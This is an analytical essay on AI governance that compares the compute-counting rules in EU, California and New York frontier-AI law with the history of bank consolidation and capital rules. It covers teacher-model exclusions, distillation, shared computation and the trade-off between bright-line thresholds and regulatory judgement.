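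Because the guidelines are this flexible, a bank can't avoid them by choosing a structure just outside a numerical limit. But the bank makes the first judgement and benefits if it finds little risk, and two supervisors may treat identical entities differently. Regulation Tomorrow's *Identification and management of step-in risk* (2017) reported that the Committee expected countries to apply the guidelines by 2020, so the guidelines have been in use for only a few years and haven't been tested by a crisis on the scale of 2007.

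A supervisor can also impose a punitive capital charge after a bank rescues an entity. This might deter rescues, but it would take capital from a bank that had just used some of it, in the middle of a crisis. Publishing the assessments may lead investors to treat the possible rescue of a fund as a promise, which would make it harder for the bank to let the fund fail.

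## Counting choices compared with consolidation tests

A model can gain abilities from computation outside its own training, much as a bank can bear risk on assets it doesn't own. Comparing compute rules with bank accounting therefore helps with some counting choices, but it misleads with others, mainly because a loan usually has one owner, while any number of models can benefit from the same computation.

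### Earlier comparisons with finance

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that a developer count all the compute it uses upstream of the finished system, including compute for creating datasets and training teacher models. If the developer couldn't get a figure, such as the compute used by queries to another company's model, it would estimate one, which they liken to the "fair value" that accountants estimate for assets. It would also file an itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption, much as companies report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

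A law can't change how fast a model's loss falls as training compute grows, so the financial economist Jón Danielsson's claim that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes" is too strong for compute. But a law can lead developers to move computation into activities it doesn't count, which would make reported totals a weaker indicator of capability.

Their main example is also weaker than it looked. They argue that the widely quoted $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model leaves out a large cost, the training of R1, which DeepSeek distilled to help make V3. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the V3 figure.

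In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) draw a different lesson from finance, that the law should regulate the company instead of the model. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it goes on sale, but a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. They think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year.

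A spending threshold would avoid many of the questions about counting operations, and large companies already keep group accounts that record their spending. But banks exploited the boundaries between entities to move assets into conduits, and companies could do the same with spending. A spending threshold therefore needs a consolidation rule too, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the target of regulation must sometimes be a group of closely related entities. Regulators would also have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as advanced AI research.

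Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, had earlier contrasted compute thresholds with the size thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that companies generally want to grow, so a size threshold gives them only a weak reason to stay small. It argues that compute is a cost developers already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

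The history of conduits makes this contrast less sharp. Banks wanted to make more loans, but equity was costly, and conduits let them hold less of it. A better distinction is that a bank could hold less equity without reducing its risk, whereas a developer that cuts compute has to find a better method or accept a weaker model. If it finds a better method, its compute total falls while the model stays as capable, and no counting rule can correct for that.

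Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. It responds to critics such as Governor Newsom, who questioned whether regulators should look at cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks.

### Exempt teachers, published data and safety work

The European Commission lets a provider leave the compute used to train a teacher model out of its count, however much the student model gained from that training. The American exemption for qualifying special-purpose entities had the same weakness, since it depended on the kind of entity, regardless of how much risk the bank had kept. That exemption required the entity to be passive, but the exclusion for teachers has no such condition. It therefore treats a developer that buys a thousand answers from a teacher the same as one that distils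 its own largest model.

The teacher is also a model, though, and its provider has to count its training compute if it places the teacher on the EU market. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include using a model only internally, if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others. A teacher that a company uses only to train commercial students might meet that description. The company could reply that the students work without the teacher once trained. If the Commission rejected that reply, the EU would cover some unreleased teachers even where the public in New York or California sees only their students.

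FASB abolished its exemption and applied the ordinary consolidation test to these entities. Under that test, a bank with little at stake could still avoid consolidating them. Deleting the exclusion for teacher models would be cruder, because the Commission's general rule covers all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The hypothetical teacher's full 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then count toward the student's total, even if the student gained very little. Casper and colleagues say the Commission's draft guidelines counted teachers' training compute, but the final version excludes it.

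Publishing synthetic data resembles selling an asset, since both are legal ways to remove something from a total. But a bank that sells a loan loses the income from it, while a developer that publishes a dataset can still train on all of it and gives up only exclusive use. In that respect, the exemption is easier to exploit than an accounting sale.

Casper and colleagues would also exempt open resources, partly because their origins are often poorly documented and partly because anyone can already use them for free. They suggest not exempting resources that the same developer released shortly before starting a model, for example within six months. This is like treating a sale with an agreed repurchase as a loan. A developer could still avoid a six-month limit by releasing the resource seven months ahead, but the limit would stop developers from releasing a resource and immediately using it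 to avoid counting its compute.

Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that thresholds don't discourage them. Bank regulators similarly gave liquidity facilities a low charge because of their stated purpose, but in the crisis these facilities protected investors about as well as full credit guarantees. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable justification for each exempt activity. That would help, but safety training takes so little computation that the exemption hardly seems worth debating.

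### Who did the computing

A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it used enough computing power itself. Bank capital rules instead count the loans a bank holds, whoever made them. A bank that buys $40 billion of loans needs capital for all of them because it now bears the losses. Similarly, the company that finishes and releases a model decides what to do with all the model's capabilities, including those that another company's computation produced.

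The parallel is closest when two subsidiaries of one group split the training of a model. Accountants consolidate subsidiaries so that a group can't hide assets by spreading them among legal entities. SB 53 already adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, which it defines by common control. Legislators could apply the same definition to computing power with a short amendment.

Common control wouldn't cover two independent companies that share the work under a contract. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, to stop them from splitting development through openly released checkpoints. The European Commission covers some of these cases by specifying who the provider is. If a company has another company develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market, the company that commissioned the model is the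 provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

No such rule covers a company that downloads an unrelated developer's weights and continues training. Accounting doesn't settle this case either, because the company would record the weights at the price it paid, which is zero, even though they might provide most of its model's capabilities. A compute regulator needs other grounds for deciding whether a small firm should take on duties because of someone else's training.

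### One third, 3% and a majority

The EU's one-third criterion for those who modify another developer's model is a round number not based on measurements, like the 3% outside equity that once let a sponsor keep an entity off its accounts. It also shares a flaw with the expected-loss test of 2003. Two companies that each add 30% to a model's training compute may both stay below the criterion, just as two investors could share a conduit's losses without either bearing a majority.

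Both tests can also depend on a figure that nobody knows well. For a conduit, that figure was the probability of a bad year, and for a modifier, it is the original model's training compute. If a modifier estimates that compute at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with a 30% margin of error, a third of the true total could be between 2.6 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

However, a bank could stay below the line with less real change than a modifier can. A bank could sell an expected-loss note for about 0.1% of a conduit's assets and keep nearly all of its exposure to a crisis. A modifier with a planned total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have to do about 8% less computation to get below a third of the hypothetical model's total, and its model might be slightly worse. The modifier could lower its count without a real change only by moving computation into something exempt, such as a published dataset.

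The criterion is also only indicative. The Commission can decide that a smaller modification has significantly changed a model, so a modifier just below the one-third threshold has less certainty than a sponsor had with 3% outside equity. That can discourage avoidance only if the Commission examines such cases.

### Counting at a date

Lehman reduced its assets just before a quarter ended and restored them a few days later. This was possible because a balance sheet records what a company has at one moment. A developer couldn't temporarily lower a compute count that ended on release day, because cumulative training compute only grows.

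A developer could train a model less before release and more afterwards, which would delay crossing a threshold. The rules mostly cover this. SB 53 counts later modifications, and the Commission expects providers to keep monitoring their compute totals. A provider that persuades the Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk must also notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

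The problem of dates is greater for a threshold based on annual spending. Suppose a company's only spending is $1.9 billion on a project that runs from July to June, split equally between the two calendar years. It spends $950 million in each year, which is below Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative $1 billion threshold. A rule that counted spending over any twelve consecutive months would avoid this.

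### Capability, power and exposure

The Commission's wide test, which counts any computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, resembles the accounting test that FASB adopted in 2009. Neither has a percentage that a company can stay just below, and both require judgement. Both are also very broad when read literally, so FASB had to postpone its test for many asset managers and the Commission needs a list of exclusions.

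But FASB's test has two conditions, so a company that could lose a lot of money on an entity doesn't consolidate it unless the company also has the power to direct the entity's most important activities. The Commission's only condition is contribution, which can extend through a series of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a new architecture, which the developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. The second model discovers another architecture for a third. Accountants can follow control through a chain of companies and stop where the control ends, but there is no equally clear place to stop following a discovery through a chain of models.

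A regulator could add something like the power condition by counting only computation that the developer performed or commissioned for the model. This would exclude the computation used to generate model-written pages collected by a web crawl, and ordinary answers to customers that the developer later reused. It would include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even if a supplier generated it. Casper and colleagues come close to this rule by counting the computation that a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships.

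Such a condition would do little about companies that distil someone else's model without permission. These companies did not control the teacher model's training and may have paid only for its answers, but they may have gained as much from it as its developer would. In these cases, a test of the student model's abilities would be more useful than either condition.

### Computation that many models share

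If a bank lends $10 billion to a subsidiary and the subsidiary buys mortgages with the money, their separate balance sheets show a total of $20 billion in assets. Consolidation cancels the internal loan, so the group reports only the mortgages. Because only one company normally has power over an entity, two unrelated groups don't usually consolidate the same entity.

Training compute works differently if a rule follows computation from model to model. Suppose the hypothetical developer trains its teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, generates one synthetic dataset with 1.5 × 10^25, and pre-trains five students on it with 6 × 10^25 each. It has performed 6.15 × 10^26 operations, but the sum of the six models' totals depends on the rule:

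| What each student's total includes | Each student (FLOP) | All six models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Also the shared dataset | 7.5 × 10^25 | 6.75 × 10^26 |
| Also the teacher's training | 3.75 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

The last sum is about three and a half times the computation the developer did. This double counting is acceptable for a threshold applied to each model separately, because no regulator needs the sum. Capital rules can also count one asset more than once. If two banks each guarantee all of a conduit's debt, each needs capital for its own guarantee, since either might have to pay. But a regulator measuring the total compute of a company or country would have to count shared computation only once, just as accountants cancel loans between companies in the same group.

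Now suppose the five students belong to five other companies, which bought the teacher's answers. Under consolidation, the teacher would stay on its developer's books, and the buyers would record only what they had purchased. For compute, this supports counting the operations that generated the answers and excluding the teacher's training, which is roughly the Commission's position. However, a seller that wants to recover its training costs will include part of them in the price of each answer, so a count in dollars may assign some of the teacher's training to the students. That share would depend on competition and pricing, and could be far from what the students learned.

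### Losses and abilities

When investors stopped buying the commercial paper that conduits issued in 2007, banks had to bear the exposures that the capital rule had left out within days. By contrast, if a developer leaves 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of trial runs out of its count, no later event will make those operations part of the model.

An exclusion therefore matters only if the ability that the computation produced reaches the model. A teacher model's worked solutions to hard problems can pass on a lot of ability, while an evaluation that nobody uses for training or selection passes on none. This makes a low compute total weaker evidence of hidden danger than a low capital requirement was of hidden risk. Because the ability has to reach the model, AI regulators can also look for it by testing the finished model before release. Bank supervisors could read the guarantees in advance, but they couldn't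 test how much the guarantees would cost in a crisis.

There is much better evidence about the effects of exclusions in finance than in AI. Repayment records show that sponsors, not investors, bore almost all the losses on conduits. Nobody has similar records of how much of a teacher model's ability its student models acquire, and bank losses can't be used to estimate it.

The evidence on motives is just as uneven. For banks, it includes the link between low equity and conduit sponsorship, but for AI developers there are only arguments about incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan say companies may have a reason to keep models just below a threshold, and Erben and colleagues warn that every definition can encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. Neither warning is evidence that a developer has done this. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, for instance,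 but that has ordinary commercial explanations.

### Bright lines and judgement

Under the 3% convention, a number largely determined whether a sponsor had to consolidate an entity, however much the sponsor could lose. Supporters of compute thresholds want them to have a smaller role. Heim and Koessler compare them to the first step in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before the site is studied thoroughly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

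The EU's procedure fits this role fairly well, because the threshold determines who must produce evidence first and judgement can correct the result in either direction. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category, because they reduce the risk without changing the capabilities that create it. It can also bring a model below the threshold under the rules by designating it.

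In California, New York and Illinois, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside the frontier rules however dangerous it is, because those states set a compute threshold with no way to correct for dangerous models below it. The history of the 3% convention is therefore a stronger warning for them than for the EU. The strength of that warning depends on how much a developer gains by staying below the threshold. A full capital charge would have turned a conduit's small profit into a loss. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents probably costs a frontier developer far less relative to its earnings, but the incentive to stay below the threshold would be closer to the conduit's if legislators attached heavier duties to it.

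Judgement also has drawbacks, including inconsistency. The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment for processing "on a large scale", and Heim and Koessler note that member states chose different thresholds for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect similar trouble from American state laws, because states with the same threshold may count compute differently. If New York's office decided by rule that synthetic data counts and a California court decided that it doesn't, the hypothetical model would be above the threshold in New York and below it in California.

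The banking history supports keeping a simple cutoff for the first decision and letting a regulator examine the facts behind the result. It gives less support to replacing the cutoff with a broad test of contribution. FASB's test works partly because auditors already examine every large company's accounts each year, and no auditors yet do the same for compute totals.

### One measure for several purposes

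Bank supervisors based capital requirements on balance sheets, which accountants had designed mainly to inform investors, so a change in accounting could change how much a bank could lend. In 2004, US regulators separated the capital requirements for conduits from the accounting rules. They could then correct the accounting result when setting the requirement, but they used this freedom to weaken it.

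Training compute also serves several purposes in the EU. It creates the presumption of systemic risk, and it is the denominator in the one-third criterion for modifiers. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25. Counting more computation therefore extends the presumption to more original models, may release some modifiers from their duties, and makes the presumption harder to rebut. A regulator could want one of these effects without the others.

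*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes and can't replace one another. Compute can be used to select models for closer attention, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Heim and Koessler also have reservations about using compute to choose a developer's safeguards. They make an exception for rules with thresholds high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies, such as a requirement that the largest compute providers identify their customers.

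Casper and colleagues instead recommend using two measures for the same purpose. Either a cost threshold or a separate compute threshold could trigger the duties. Text written by people costs a lot but takes almost no computation, while text written by models is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer that avoided one threshold would tend to approach the other. Prices are also easier to audit than operations when a developer buys answers from another company.

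American banks had to meet two capital ratios, which made avoidance more complicated but didn't prevent it. New York's original law also set two thresholds, one for compute and one for cost, but it covered only models that exceeded both, so a developer could avoid it by staying below either one.
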